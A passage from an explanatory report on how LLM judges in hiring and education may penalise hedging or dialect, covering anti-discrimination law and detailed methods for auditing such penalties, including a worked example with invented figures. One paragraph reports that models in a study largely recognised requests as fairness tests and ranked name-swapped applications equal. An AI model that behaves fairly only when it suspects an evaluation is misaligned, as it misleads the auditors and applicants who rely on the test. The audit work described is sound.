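Out of 1,000 women, 88 get an interview instead of 100, a ratio of 0.88. With Leaper and Robnett's figure of 0.10 for adults who weren't undergraduates, the ratio would be 0.95.

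A dialect is closer to a yes-or-no feature, so the formula changes slightly. If using the feature lowers a score by $D$, and shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the two groups use it, the gap is $D \times (p_1 - p_2)$. When everyone in the first group uses it and nobody in the second does, the gap is $D$. If we also assume $D$ is 0.3, only 5.7% of the first group would reach the cutoff, for an impact ratio of 0.57. Real groups rarely divide this completely. Many Black Americans don't speak African American English, and some who do would switch to Standard American English for an interview.

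These calculations assume that both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread. Small departures from either assumption matter a lot near a high cutoff. If women had the same average as men but a 5% narrower spread, 8.9% of them would reach the cutoff, so a ratio of 0.89 could arise without any style penalty.

The first formula also assumes that every extra hedge lowers the score by the same amount, whoever says it. In Bongiorno and colleagues' study, listeners marked down the tentative woman but not the tentative man. An evaluator that did the same would score women lower than men even when both hedged equally often.

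The gender gap can be small even when a benchmark shows a large penalty for hedging, because the benchmark compares hedged answers with unhedged ones, while women and men both hedge. Kharchenko and colleagues found an average penalty of 0.67 points on a five-point scale, and one of their hedged answers has about 56 hedges per 1,000 words. If that density is typical and each hedge lowers the score by the same amount, the difference Arnell reported between women and men, about 1.8 hedges per 1,000 words, would produce a gap of 0.02 points.

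The judge might instead deduct the full 0.67 points from any answer that contains a hedge, but this wouldn't change the result much. If hedges fall at random in 100-word answers, about 89% of one sex's answers and 87% of the other's would contain at least one, so the gap would be about 0.01 points.

Most of the penalty therefore falls on people who hedge heavily, whether they are women or men. With $b$ at 0.3, someone who hedges two standard deviations more than average loses 0.6 standard deviations in score, almost nine times the gap between women and men.

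### Where software scores people

At a 2021 hearing, experts told the California Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's rules against employment discrimination, that employers commonly use algorithmic tools at every stage of hiring, including to screen CVs and analyse interviews (California Civil Rights Council, 2024). The hearing took place before ChatGPT existed, so this is evidence about automated hiring in general, not LLM judges.

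Workday, whose software handles job applications for many large employers, told a court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its tools since 2020. That figure includes applications that a recruiter read and rejected, so it isn't a count of automated decisions.

A hedging penalty probably has little effect on CV screening, since few people write phrases such as "I think" on a CV. It could have more effect in recorded interviews. HireVue, a large provider of these interviews, announced in 2021 that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces, but it continued to assess what they said.

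The most relevant complaint about speech also involves HireVue. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and its federal counterpart on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who had sought a promotion at the software company Intuit. According to the complaint, she recorded a video interview on HireVue's platform, and Intuit turned her down, advising her among other things to practise active listening. The ACLU argues that automatic speech recognition works less well for deaf speakers and people whose dialect or accent differs from that of typical white speakers. HireVue called the complaint meritless and said Intuit hadn't used an AI assessment for this interview.

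Speech recognition errors aren't strictly a style penalty, because they change the words the evaluator receives. A candidate might say "I'd index the table" in an unfamiliar accent and lose points because the transcript has "I'd end up at the table". A test that starts from correct transcripts would miss this problem.

In December 2023, Texas began using software to give the first score to written answers in its state school tests. The state planned to send about a quarter of the answers to human scorers, including some with a lot of slang or words from another language. That might protect students who write in dialect, if the human scorers don't also mark the dialect down. The software was trained on human marks and isn't a chatbot, so the results for LLM judges may not apply to it.

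### The four-fifths guideline

In 1978 four US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for spotting discrimination in hiring. They generally treat it as evidence of "adverse impact" if one racial, ethnic or sex group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. A test that selects 10% of men and 7% of women has an impact ratio of 0.7, so it fails. The gender gap in the example above has a ratio of 0.88, so it passes.

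Whether a test is legal depends on more than whether its ratio falls below 0.8. An employer can defend a ratio below 0.8 by showing that the test is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Applicants can challenge a test with a ratio above 0.8 if the difference is statistically and practically significant.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects, which don't require proof that the employer meant to discriminate. The order doesn't stop applicants from bringing such cases themselves.

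At a 10% selection rate, the ratio of the groups' selection rates falls below 0.8 once the gap in scores exceeds about 0.12 standard deviations. With $d$ at 0.23, a gap that large would require a penalty of 0.54 standard deviations per standard deviation of hedging, almost double the assumed value. So a gender gap from hedging would push the ratio below the guideline's threshold only if the evaluator penalized hedges very strongly, or if the gap added to some other disadvantage.

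Chance makes small gaps even harder to see. An employer would need roughly 10,000 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between selection rates of 10% and 8.8% at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing average scores instead of selection rates would take about 3,300 from each group. In small samples, chance can also make a gap appear large. If an employer selects five of 50 men and three of 50 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.6, but a difference of two people could easily be luck.

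### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, uses impact ratios too. An employer may not use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Hispanic women. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though the published figure might help someone sue under another law.

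For tools that give scores, the auditor doesn't use the employer's actual cutoff. The auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample and then divides one share by the other. Because group gaps show up most clearly among the highest scorers, this choice makes the ratios look better. With two groups of equal size and the same bell curves as before, the ratios are:

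| Group gap (standard deviations) | Impact ratio, cutoff at the top 10% of the higher group | Impact ratio, cutoff at the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.79 |

At an employer that interviews the top 10%, a gap of 0.2 would clearly fail the four-fifths guideline, but the employer's audit would report 0.85. A tool used to pick a few people from thousands can therefore score above four-fifths in an audit and still select groups at very unequal rates.

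The audit also can't detect a penalty against a group it doesn't count. It has no category for second-language speakers, social class or regional dialect. A ratio for Asian candidates combines people who grew up speaking English in Queens with people who learned it as adults, and a heavy penalty on the second group might hardly change the ratio.

Averaging results across all Black applicants can hide even a penalty closely tied to race. Suppose 40% of Black applicants use African American English in a recorded interview, nobody else does, and using it lowers their scores by 0.3 standard deviations. At the 10% cutoff, 5.7% of these speakers succeed, compared with 10% of other Black applicants, so 8.3% of Black applicants succeed overall. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.83, which meets the guideline, although the ratio for the speakers who bear the penalty is 0.57.

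Two effects can also cancel out. If women's answers are slightly better than men's and the evaluator takes off about as much for hedging, the impact ratio is about 1 even though the women lose points they earned. Something similar could happen with race, since Törnberg found that models gave a small bonus to typically Black names and a large penalty to African American English. An impact ratio combines everything that affects a decision, so matched pairs are needed to show whether style played a part.

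Many employers also publish no audit. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for their 2024 paper *Null Compliance*, they found audit reports from only 18. This doesn't prove that the other 373 broke the law, because an employer that decides its tool doesn't "substantially assist" a decision has nothing to publish.

### California

California's rules on automated decisions in employment took effect on 1 October 2025. An automated system may violate existing state law if it harms applicants because of a protected characteristic such as gender, race or disability (California Civil Rights Council, *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination*, 2025). Employers must keep the data from these systems for at least four years, which should make it easier to investigate a score later.

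California's rules come closer than most to naming style. According to Foley & Lardner's *California Leads the Way with New Regulations Addressing Use of AI*, the rules give the example of a system that analyses an applicant's tone of voice, which may discriminate by race, national origin, gender or disability. Duane Morris, another law firm, says the rules also flag systems that consider accents. These examples mainly concern how a person sounds, so they don't settle how the rules treat software that marks down "I think" in a transcript.

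The rules also define a "proxy" as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. Dialect may well qualify as a proxy for race, since most speakers of African American English are Black. Hedging probably wouldn't qualify as one for gender, because women and men differ so little in how much they hedge.

California doesn't require employers to test for bias, but Foley & Lardner note that the rules refer to evidence of anti-bias testing "or the lack of evidence". An employer that has tested carefully can better defend itself, and the quality and scope of the test matter.

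A separate set of California rules, issued under the state's privacy law, starts on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that these rules apply only to businesses the privacy law covers, so many automated systems may fall outside them.

### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the new act on 14 May 2026, and its main duties start on 1 January 2027. The act covers technology that produces scores, rankings or recommendations and materially influences decisions about employment, education and several other areas.

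According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), an official summary of the act, employers must tell people that they use such a tool. If a decision goes against someone, the employer has 30 days to describe the tool's role in plain language. The applicant can then ask for wrong personal data to be corrected and for a human to review the decision. Developers must tell employers about a tool's known limitations, which could include a style penalty the developer has found. The summary doesn't mention any duty to compare groups' scores.

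An applicant who lost points for hedging would have trouble using these rights. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) excludes opinions, predictions and scores from the right to correct data. The applicant could perhaps have an inaccurate transcript corrected, but not a low score based on an accurate one.

The human review looks more promising. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, must consider the primary evidence and may not simply default to the software's output. However, the employer only has to offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable". A person who reads or hears the original answer may also mark down hedges, and in the Duke experiments, warning listeners about speech style didn't significantly reduce the penalty.

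The act also exempts software that only summarises information for a human and doesn't produce a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. It isn't obvious whether this exemption covers an LLM that summarises an interview and describes the candidate as "hesitant".

Colorado's attorney general enforces the act and, until 2030, must give a company 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed. The act gives applicants no new right to sue, though they can still sue for discrimination under existing law. The detailed rules were still in draft in October 2026. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office had kept the January date but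 said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and a penalty for hedging that nobody had noticed would hardly be egregious or intentional.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts stricter requirements on uses it classifies as high-risk. *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists software that evaluates job candidates and software that evaluates what students have learned, so it covers both automated interviews and essay marking. The European Commission gives the example of a system that scores applicants' written or spoken answers on "linguistic and substantive criteria" and ranks the applicants for interview.

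Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and the systems must allow human oversight. The European Union postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for hiring and education in an amendment dated 8 July 2026, partly because technical standards were missing. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, European standards bodies had published one of the standards for high-risk systems by then and were still working on the rest.

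A system on the market before December 2027 has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For an interview scorer built on an LLM, whether it has to comply could depend on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. A new model could easily alter the style penalty, since models differ so much in how they treat hedges.

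Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned most software that infers people's emotions at work or in education from biometric data such as their voice. The Commission interprets this to include recruitment, so software that inferred nervousness from a candidate's voice would probably break the rule. The ban doesn't cover software that infers nervousness from "um, I think" in a transcript, because text isn't biometric data.

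### *Mobley v. Workday*

In the best-known US lawsuit over automated hiring, which began in 2023, Derek Mobley claims that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He also alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

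Workday sells software to employers and doesn't make these hiring decisions in its own name, so the case also tests whether a vendor can be liable. In 2024 the court refused to dismiss the claim that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 it let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age discrimination claim.

Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reported in June that a federal judge had refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday. The company had also argued that California's civil rights laws didn't apply. According to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, the judge called this argument "odd" because it would seem to expose a California company to the laws of all 50 states and of countries around the world. The June ruling allows the claims to continue but doesn't establish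 that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

A claim similar to Mobley's could cover a style penalty, although that case isn't about hedging or dialect. Under federal employment law, people who sue over unequal effects normally have to identify the specific practice that caused them, but they may challenge the whole decision process if they can show that its parts can't be separated for analysis. An applicant facing an LLM judge that produces a single score might therefore not have to prove that style caused the gap, though the gap would still have to be large enough to show up in the selection rates.

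## How would an audit detect a style penalty?

To detect a style penalty, an auditor has the evaluator score pairs of answers that have the same content but differ in style, and tests whether the scores differ. Scoring takes little effort, so most of the work is making sure the content of each pair matches and measuring how much the scores would change after any rewording.

### Choosing features and collecting answers

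The auditor should start with features that one group uses more than another in recordings or transcripts. Women and men differ in their use of hedges and tag questions, though the difference is small. "Lovely" is a worse choice, since Taylor found no gender difference in the use of Lakoff's "feminine" adjectives.

The feature also has to be reasonably common in the texts that the evaluator scores. Van Koevering and Field counted how often the features they planned to test appeared in WildChat's real chatbot requests, and hedges were about eight times as common as tag questions. At those rates, even a large penalty for tag questions would lower people's scores less in total than a moderate one for hedges.

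Next, the auditor needs real answers. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) argue in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* that a test of a deployed system should use text like what its users would send, which rules out old tweets for most purposes. For an interview scorer, the auditor could pay people from each group to answer interview questions aloud. The transcripts should keep "um" only if the real system's transcripts do. The auditor can then remove the hedges from the answers of people who hedged and compare the scores to see how many points those people lose.

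### Writing the pairs

Adding or removing a hedge can easily change the claim. Kharchenko and colleagues wrote a prompt instructing the judge to give certain pairs of answers the same rating. In one pair, the direct candidate says "I know how to use Python and SQL" and the hedged candidate says they are "fairly comfortable" using them. In another, one candidate says they learned about the company's recent expansion, while the other says they believe they "saw something about" it. An employer could reasonably prefer the direct candidate in both cases, so a lower score for the hedged one wouldn't show a style penalty.

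One remedy is to ask the speakers how certain they were. If a volunteer said "I think the query has no index" and confirms afterwards that they were certain, the editor can delete "I think" without overstating what they knew. If they were only 70% sure, the pair doesn't belong in the test.

Language models can write thousands of pairs quickly, but they sometimes change facts. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) audited systems that choose remedies for complaints about US financial companies. Two models were told to rewrite each complaint in 36 styles without changing any facts. The styles varied with the writer's supposed age, education, social status and type of area. Two other models then compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals. Claude Opus 5.5 found a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of them, and GPT-5.2 found one in 11.7%. Only 1.8% were flagged by both,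 so one model's approval is weak evidence that the facts in a pair match.

Many of the flagged changes concerned amounts of money, who was responsible, or how certain the writer was. Changes in certainty are especially problematic for a test of hedging. Priest also repeated the analysis without the flagged rewrites and found almost the same differences between styles. Repeating the analysis this way would be a useful check in any audit.

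Length is another problem, because hedges add words. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested whether a small Qwen model preferred longer answers by padding good answers with repeated sentences. The model chose the padded version in 7.5% of English comparisons and 25% of Hindi ones, though these figures are rough because there were only 40 comparisons per language. If a judge scores long answers higher and hedged answers lower, the two effects partly cancel, and the auditor underestimates the penalty for hedging.

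The auditor can separate the effect of hedging from the effect of length by adding a third version that is as long as the hedged one but has no hedges, perhaps because it restates the question. Which comparison matters depends on the audit's purpose. Someone who hedges a lot gives longer answers, so the difference in score between the hedged and plain versions is still what that person would gain or lose by hedging.

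### Tools that convert text into a dialect

Few auditors can write convincing African American English or Indian English themselves, so some use software to convert text into these dialects. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022) built the best-known tool, Multi-VALUE, from a database of English dialects compiled by linguists. It has rules for 189 grammatical features and covers 50 dialects. Each rule makes one change at a suitable place in a Standard American English sentence, such as turning "He speaks English" into "He speak English". The software applies a feature every time if the dialect requires it, 60% of the time if it is moderately common, and 30% of the time if it is rare.

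Ziems and colleagues had native speakers check 92 of the rules, and every rule was right more than 81% of the time. Whole questions did worse, because errors accumulate across changes. Speakers accepted 82.7% of the converted questions in Chicano English but only 66.1% of those in Indian English, which had more changes per question. If each of eight changes in a question has a 95% chance of being right, all eight will be right only about 66% of the time. Only one of the 72 people who checked the rules spoke urban African American English.

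The rules also apply each feature independently, whereas people combine features and adjust them to the situation. An earlier tool, *VALUE* (2022), changes text as much as possible to stress-test systems, according to its documentation. Mire and colleagues used its grammar rules to produce their converted texts, and all 17 reward models preferred Standard American English to those texts. When Harvey and colleagues used Multi-VALUE, it made so many changes to some Appalachian English sentences that they lost their meaning, and the researchers had to generate new ones. It left many Chicano English sentences unchanged. Comparing the penalties for those two dialects would partly measure how many features the database lists for each.

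Dialect text produced by software can also be easier for a model than text written by speakers. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, paid 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 reasoning problems. GPT-4o solved 83.2% of the originals and 71.6% of the rewritten versions. When software converted the problems by rules, models' accuracy fell less, even with the most extreme conversion. The speakers used phrases that no grammar rule would produce, such as "wrap it up" where the original said "encode the answer". Although the study tested how well models solve problems, it shows that software can miss much of how people write.

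Pairs written by people can have faults too. Harvey and colleagues examined the 2,019 paired tweets that Hofmann and colleagues, Kondapally and colleagues, and Mire and colleagues all used. The people who translated the tweets into Standard American English were told to fix punctuation, remove emoticons and expand abbreviations. They were also told to keep most swear words, but in more than 10% of the pairs the original has more swearing than the translation. A model that prefers the translation may therefore be reacting to politeness or punctuation as well as dialect.

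Harvey and colleagues recommend using text from speakers of a dialect where possible and a tested tool such as Multi-VALUE otherwise. They advise against asking an LLM to imitate the dialect, because LLMs tend to exaggerate its features.

### Checking meaning and naturalness

Speakers of the variety should check every pair, or at least a large random sample. They should rate meaning and naturalness separately, since a text can pass one test and fail the other. Mire and colleagues used pronunciation rules that speakers rated 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

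An audit should use a strict test of whether a rewrite preserves meaning. Van Koevering and Field asked raters whether each rewritten request still described the same task, and most raters agreed that it did for 57 of 60 requests. That test suits chatbot requests but is too loose for interview answers, because "I led the project" and "I helped with the project" answer the same question but describe different roles.

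Lin and colleagues used a more thorough procedure. Speakers of African American English edited each other's work for naturalness, and other people checked that the numbers and conditions were still there. GPT-4o looked for further mistakes, and a person reviewed everything it flagged. Any faulty text went back to the speakers until it passed.

Some published validation figures are easy to misread. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports 91.3% "semantic agreement" for a collection of tweets and translations. This is how often three native speakers gave the same answer about whether a pair matched in meaning, not the share of pairs that matched.

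That study also checked for translation mistakes by having a model translate each tweet into Standard American English and then back into African American English. If the system under test treated the original tweet and the back-translation differently, something other than dialect had probably changed, so the researchers dropped the example. However, this also removes borderline texts, whose verdict changes after almost any rewording, and a small style penalty is most likely to matter for those texts.

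Automatic similarity scores are a weak substitute for readers. Yang used a model that rates how close two texts are in meaning, with a maximum score of 1. Pairs of tweets in the two dialects averaged 0.92, and unrelated texts averaged 0.41. Such a score can reveal that the wrong tweet was translated, but it may hardly change when "always" becomes "usually".

### Control rewrites

Suppose hedged answers score 0.2 points lower than plain ones. The hedges might be the cause, or the scorer might score any edited answer lower than the original. An auditor can test this with a neutral paraphrase, in which the same editor rewrites the answer to about the same extent but leaves the hedges unchanged. The auditor then checks how far the score moves.

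Priest's results show why this is necessary. One of the audited systems, Jev, gives a probability for each possible remedy. The distance between two sets of probabilities is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The average distances were:

| Comparison | Distance |
|---|---|
| The same text, scored twice | 0.021 |
| The same text, with the possible remedies in reverse order | 0.058 |
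| Two paraphrases in the same style | 0.091 |
| Two paraphrases in different styles | 0.092 |

Almost the same difference as in the last row appears when the style stays the same, so an auditor who looked only at that row might overestimate how strongly the system reacts to writing style. Priest estimates that style accounts for 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint, while about 47% comes from which of the two models did the rewriting. An auditor who used only one rewriter could easily mistake that model's tendencies for the effect of the style.

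Dialect tests need another control because a model may simply have trouble with unfamiliar strings of letters. The auditor adds random typing errors to the standard version until it is as hard for a language model to predict as the dialect version. Lin and colleagues did this with their reasoning problems. The two larger of the three models they tested still did worse on African American English than on equally unpredictable text with typing errors, so unfamiliarity alone couldn't explain those two models' results.

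Testing one feature at a time can reveal a specific fault that a developer could fix. Harvey and colleagues asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, about particular products. It answered 6% of questions incorrectly when they included a form of "to be" ("Is this jacket machine washable?"). When the researchers left it out, as speakers of African American English often do ("This jacket machine washable?"), Rufus got 69% wrong, usually because it searched for other products.

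Finally, the auditor should include answers that deserve a different score. Priest added a documented bank error to some complaints and made others the customer's own fault. The gap between these two versions was 49 to 387 times as large as the biggest difference between styles, depending on the system. If a scorer gives the same score to an answer that has lost its main point, then scoring hedged and unhedged answers alike is little evidence that it is fair.

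### Scoring the versions

Auditors should submit each version to the scorer several times, each time in a separate conversation, in random order and with the employer's settings. Random order matters because a provider may change the model during the audit. If auditors submitted every plain answer on Monday and every hedged answer on Friday, the effect of an update on Wednesday could look like a style penalty.

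When a judge compares two answers, the auditor needs to test each pair in both orders. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), a study of models that respond to speech, counts a pair as a tie if the judge's choice changes with the order. KC found that the small Qwen model gave the same verdict in both orders for only 63% of English pairs and 48% of Swahili pairs, so verdicts from a single order would have been very unreliable.

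Showing a judge both versions of the same answer can also give a misleading result. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five recent models applications for jobs, loans and medical care. When four applications differed only in the applicant's name, the models ranked them equal every time. This may not reflect fairness, because the models also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test about 89% of the time. It is safer to place each version among different candidates' answers of varying quality, as a real employer would.

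But both versions must face the same competition. In one of their tests, Vohra and Ravikiran found that applicants with Black names scored 0.32 points lower. Those names happened to be on weaker applications, and the difference shrank to 0.01 when they compared names on the same applications.

### What to measure

The main measure is the style penalty, reported with a confidence interval. An auditor who tests ten features should correct for the number of tests, because at the usual 5% level, ten independent tests have about a 40% chance of showing at least one effect that isn't there.

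An average can hide changes that matter to individuals. Priest found that no group of writing styles changed the chance of getting money by more than half a percentage point, yet two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. The auditor should therefore report the share of verdicts that change in each direction, as in EMBER's verdict switch rate, and compare it with the share that change after a neutral paraphrase.

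An audit of a hiring system also needs to apply the employer's real cutoff, since a small penalty matters most when many candidates score close to the cutoff.

An audit can also measure how the score changes as hedges accumulate. The editor writes versions of one answer with zero, two, four and eight hedges per 100 words. If the score declines steadily, each hedge lowers it by about the same amount. If the score drops at the first hedge and then stays level, the penalty affects almost everyone, because almost everyone hedges sometimes. This test also shows how much a person loses by hedging slightly more than average, a figure missing from existing research on LLM judges.

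The last measure is whether the penalty depends on who is speaking. The auditor puts a woman's name and a man's name on both versions of each answer and calculates:

$$(s_{\text{plain}} - s_{\text{hedged}})_{\text{woman}} - (s_{\text{plain}} - s_{\text{hedged}})_{\text{man}}$$

A positive result means that hedging costs women more, as it did with Bongiorno and colleagues' listeners.

### How many pairs are enough?

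Let $d$ be the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, an auditor needs roughly:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{7.84}{d^2}$$

Here 1.96 is the number of standard errors a result must reach to be significant, and 0.84 is the extra margin needed to reach significance 80% of the time. Detecting a $d$ of 0.25 requires about 125 pairs, and detecting a $d$ of 0.1 requires 784.

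Scoring the same pair again isn't the same as adding a pair. Kharchenko and colleagues drew ten questions at random from 100 for each of 20 interviews, which gives 200 ratings per style but only about 88 different questions on average. Repeated scoring removes the scorer's own randomness but not the differences between pairs:

$$\text{variance of the differences} = \sigma_{\text{pairs}}^2 + \frac{2\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{r}$$

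In this formula, $\sigma_{\text{pairs}}$ is the standard deviation of the true penalty across pairs, $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ is the standard deviation of one text's score across runs, and $r$ is the number of runs per text. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.5 points and the auditor wants to detect a penalty of 0.1 points. With one run per text, the audit needs about 670 pairs. With five runs it needs about 360, but no number of runs can bring it below about 280.

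Testing whether the penalty differs between women and men takes many more pairs than detecting the penalty itself. The test subtracts one noisy difference from another, which doubles the variance if the two are independent. If the gap between women and men is also half as large as the penalty, the auditor needs eight times as many pairs.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that there is no penalty, so the auditor should decide in advance how large a penalty would matter and then check whether the data exclude it. Vohra and Ravikiran chose 0.090 rating points, the size of an effect in earlier research, and their hiring data excluded anything above 0.084. To test their analysis, they also added artificial differences of known size to one set of rankings. The analysis measured a difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but it couldn't reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero.

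### Comparing real answers that have no twin

Matched pairs show how a scorer reacts to the features the auditor thought to test. Real answers contain many other features, so an auditor may also want to compare groups directly. This comparison is difficult because the groups' answers may differ in quality.

Exam designers have a method for this called *differential item functioning*. A question functions differently for two groups if people of equal ability get different results on it depending on their group. For an interview scorer, the equivalent is that answers of equal quality should get the same average score:

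$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid q,\ \text{group A}] = \mathbb{E}[s \mid q,\ \text{group B}]$$

Here $s$ is the scorer's mark and $q$ is a separate measure of quality. An auditor can sort the answers by $q$ and compare the groups' marks at each level, or regress $s$ on $q$ and group. The gap may vary with quality. For example, a hedge might lower the mark of a borderline answer by a full point but have no effect on an outstanding one.

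The more closely the software's bias matches that of the human expert who supplies $q$, the fairer the software will appear in the audit. Suppose a hedged answer deserves a 4, but the expert dislikes hedging and gives it a 3. The auditor will then compare it with plain answers that deserve a 3. If the software also gives it a 3, the groups will appear to be treated equally, although the speaker has lost a point.

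Random errors in $q$ can instead create a gap when the scorer has no bias, as examiners' mistakes may have done in Gayed's study of essays. If one group's answers are better on average, they will also tend to be somewhat better among answers with the same $q$, so a fair scorer will give them higher marks.

The best quality measures depend as little as possible on style. For a technical question, the auditor can check an answer against a list of facts or run the candidate's code. For a question about past work, experts could rate a list of the candidate's claims instead of the transcript, though whoever writes the list may leave out claims that sounded doubtful.

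Changing a candidate's stated identity doesn't control for differences in the quality of their answers. According to *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025), the gap in scores between British and Indian interview transcripts remained after Rao and colleagues swapped details such as gender, caste and region, but the answers themselves still differed.

### A worked audit

In this example, an employer uses an LLM judge to score each candidate's five interview answers from 1 to 5 and advances candidates who average at least 3.5. The numbers below are invented, but a real audit would use the same calculations.

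The auditor decides that a penalty of 0.12 points would matter. In a small trial, the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.6, so $d$ is 0.2 and the audit needs 196 interviews. The auditor pays 200 software engineers to record answers and asks them afterwards which of their hedges expressed real doubt. Editors then write three new versions of each interview. In the first, they reword the answers but keep the hedges. In the second, they remove the hedges that expressed no doubt. In the third, they keep the original wording but leave out the main technical point. Other engineers check that the first two versions make the same claims as the original. The judge scores every answer five times in random order, for a total of 20,000 scores.

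| Version | Average score | Interviews that advance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.42 | 92 of 200 |
| Reworded, hedges kept | 3.44 | 93 of 200 |
| Reworded, hedges removed | 3.57 | 105 of 200 |
| Main technical point removed | 2.60 | 9 of 200 |

The fairest comparison is between the two reworded versions, because editors worked on both. In that comparison, the hedges lower the score by 0.13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.21. Leaving out the main technical point lowers it by 0.82 points, about six times as much, so the judge does respond to content.

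Removing the hedges changes 24 decisions, 18 in the candidate's favour and 6 against. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. Rewording the original while keeping the hedges changes 21 decisions, 11 one way and 10 the other. The employer therefore has two problems. The judge penalises hedging, and rewording alone changes its decision for one candidate in ten.

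The auditor also adds hedges in steps and finds that each extra hedge per 100 words lowers the score by about 0.04 points. Women in Arnell's interviews used about 0.18 more hedges per 100 words than men, which would produce a gender gap of less than 0.01 points. With names attached, the penalty is 0.15 for women and 0.11 for men. The interval for the difference runs from −0.08 to 0.16, so the auditor can't tell whether hedging lowers women's scores more than men's.

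### The access an auditor needs

Much of this requires only the ability to submit answers and see the scores. Harvey and colleagues designed their method so that outsiders could use it, and they tested Rufus by typing 720 questions into Amazon's app. They also built an imitation of Rufus from GPT-4o-mini and a prompt they found online. It matched Rufus more than 90% of the time on when to express uncertainty or ask for clarification, though this is weaker evidence of similarity if both systems usually just answered. An auditor can use an imitation to decide what to test, but should confirm any important result on the real system.

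An interview scorer is harder to test from outside. Applicants normally get one attempt and may never see a score, and submitting hundreds of fake applications would waste recruiters' time. The auditor therefore needs the employer or vendor to provide a test account that returns raw scores. If the model's probability for each mark is also available, the auditor can detect a penalty too small to change a whole-number rating.

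The auditor also needs to know the cutoff and how the system combines scores. The prompt and rubric help explain a result, but the audit can measure a penalty without them. To test for errors in speech recognition, the auditor must be able to submit recordings as well as transcripts. Comparing real candidates requires their past answers and each person's group, which only the employer is likely to have. The vendor should say when it changes the underlying model, because the audit's results may not apply to the new one.

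### What the results would mean

| Result | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| Hedges lower the score and neutral rewording doesn't | The scorer penalises hedges in answers like these. Whether it should depends on what the score is for. |
| Hedges and neutral rewording lower the score equally | The scorer may dislike edited text. The audit has found no penalty for hedges. |
| A dialect and random typing errors lower the score equally | The scorer may have trouble with any unusual text. Speakers of the dialect still lose points. |
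| The score doesn't change, the interval is narrow, and missing content lowers the score | Any penalty for this style is probably too small to matter in answers like these. |
| The score doesn't change, but the interval is wide or missing content has no effect | The audit can't rule out a penalty. |
| The average doesn't change, but hedges change more verdicts than rewording does | Hedges make the scorer less consistent without lowering scores overall. |
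| Hedges lower the score, but the groups hedge equally often | People who hedge lose points. There is no group gap unless the penalty depends on who is speaking. |
| Real answers of equal measured quality get different scores, but the matched pairs don't | The scorer may react to a feature that the pairs didn't include, or the quality measure may be wrong. |

An audit's conclusions about a dialect also depend on who wrote the text. Harvey and colleagues would treat a penalty on text that people wrote as possible evidence of bias against the dialect's speakers. If Multi-VALUE produced the text, they would conclude only that the system is biased against text with those features. That finding could still justify asking a vendor to investigate, but estimating how many points Black or Indian candidates lose would require their own answers.

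## What reduces a style penalty?

Telling an LLM judge to ignore hedging usually reduces the penalty only a little, and in some models increases it. Retraining works better, but a retrained judge may lose some of its ability to tell good answers from bad ones. Developers can also rewrite every answer into one style before scoring or correct the scores afterwards, but both methods work less well when style carries information about quality.

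### Instructions and fine-tuning for LLM judges

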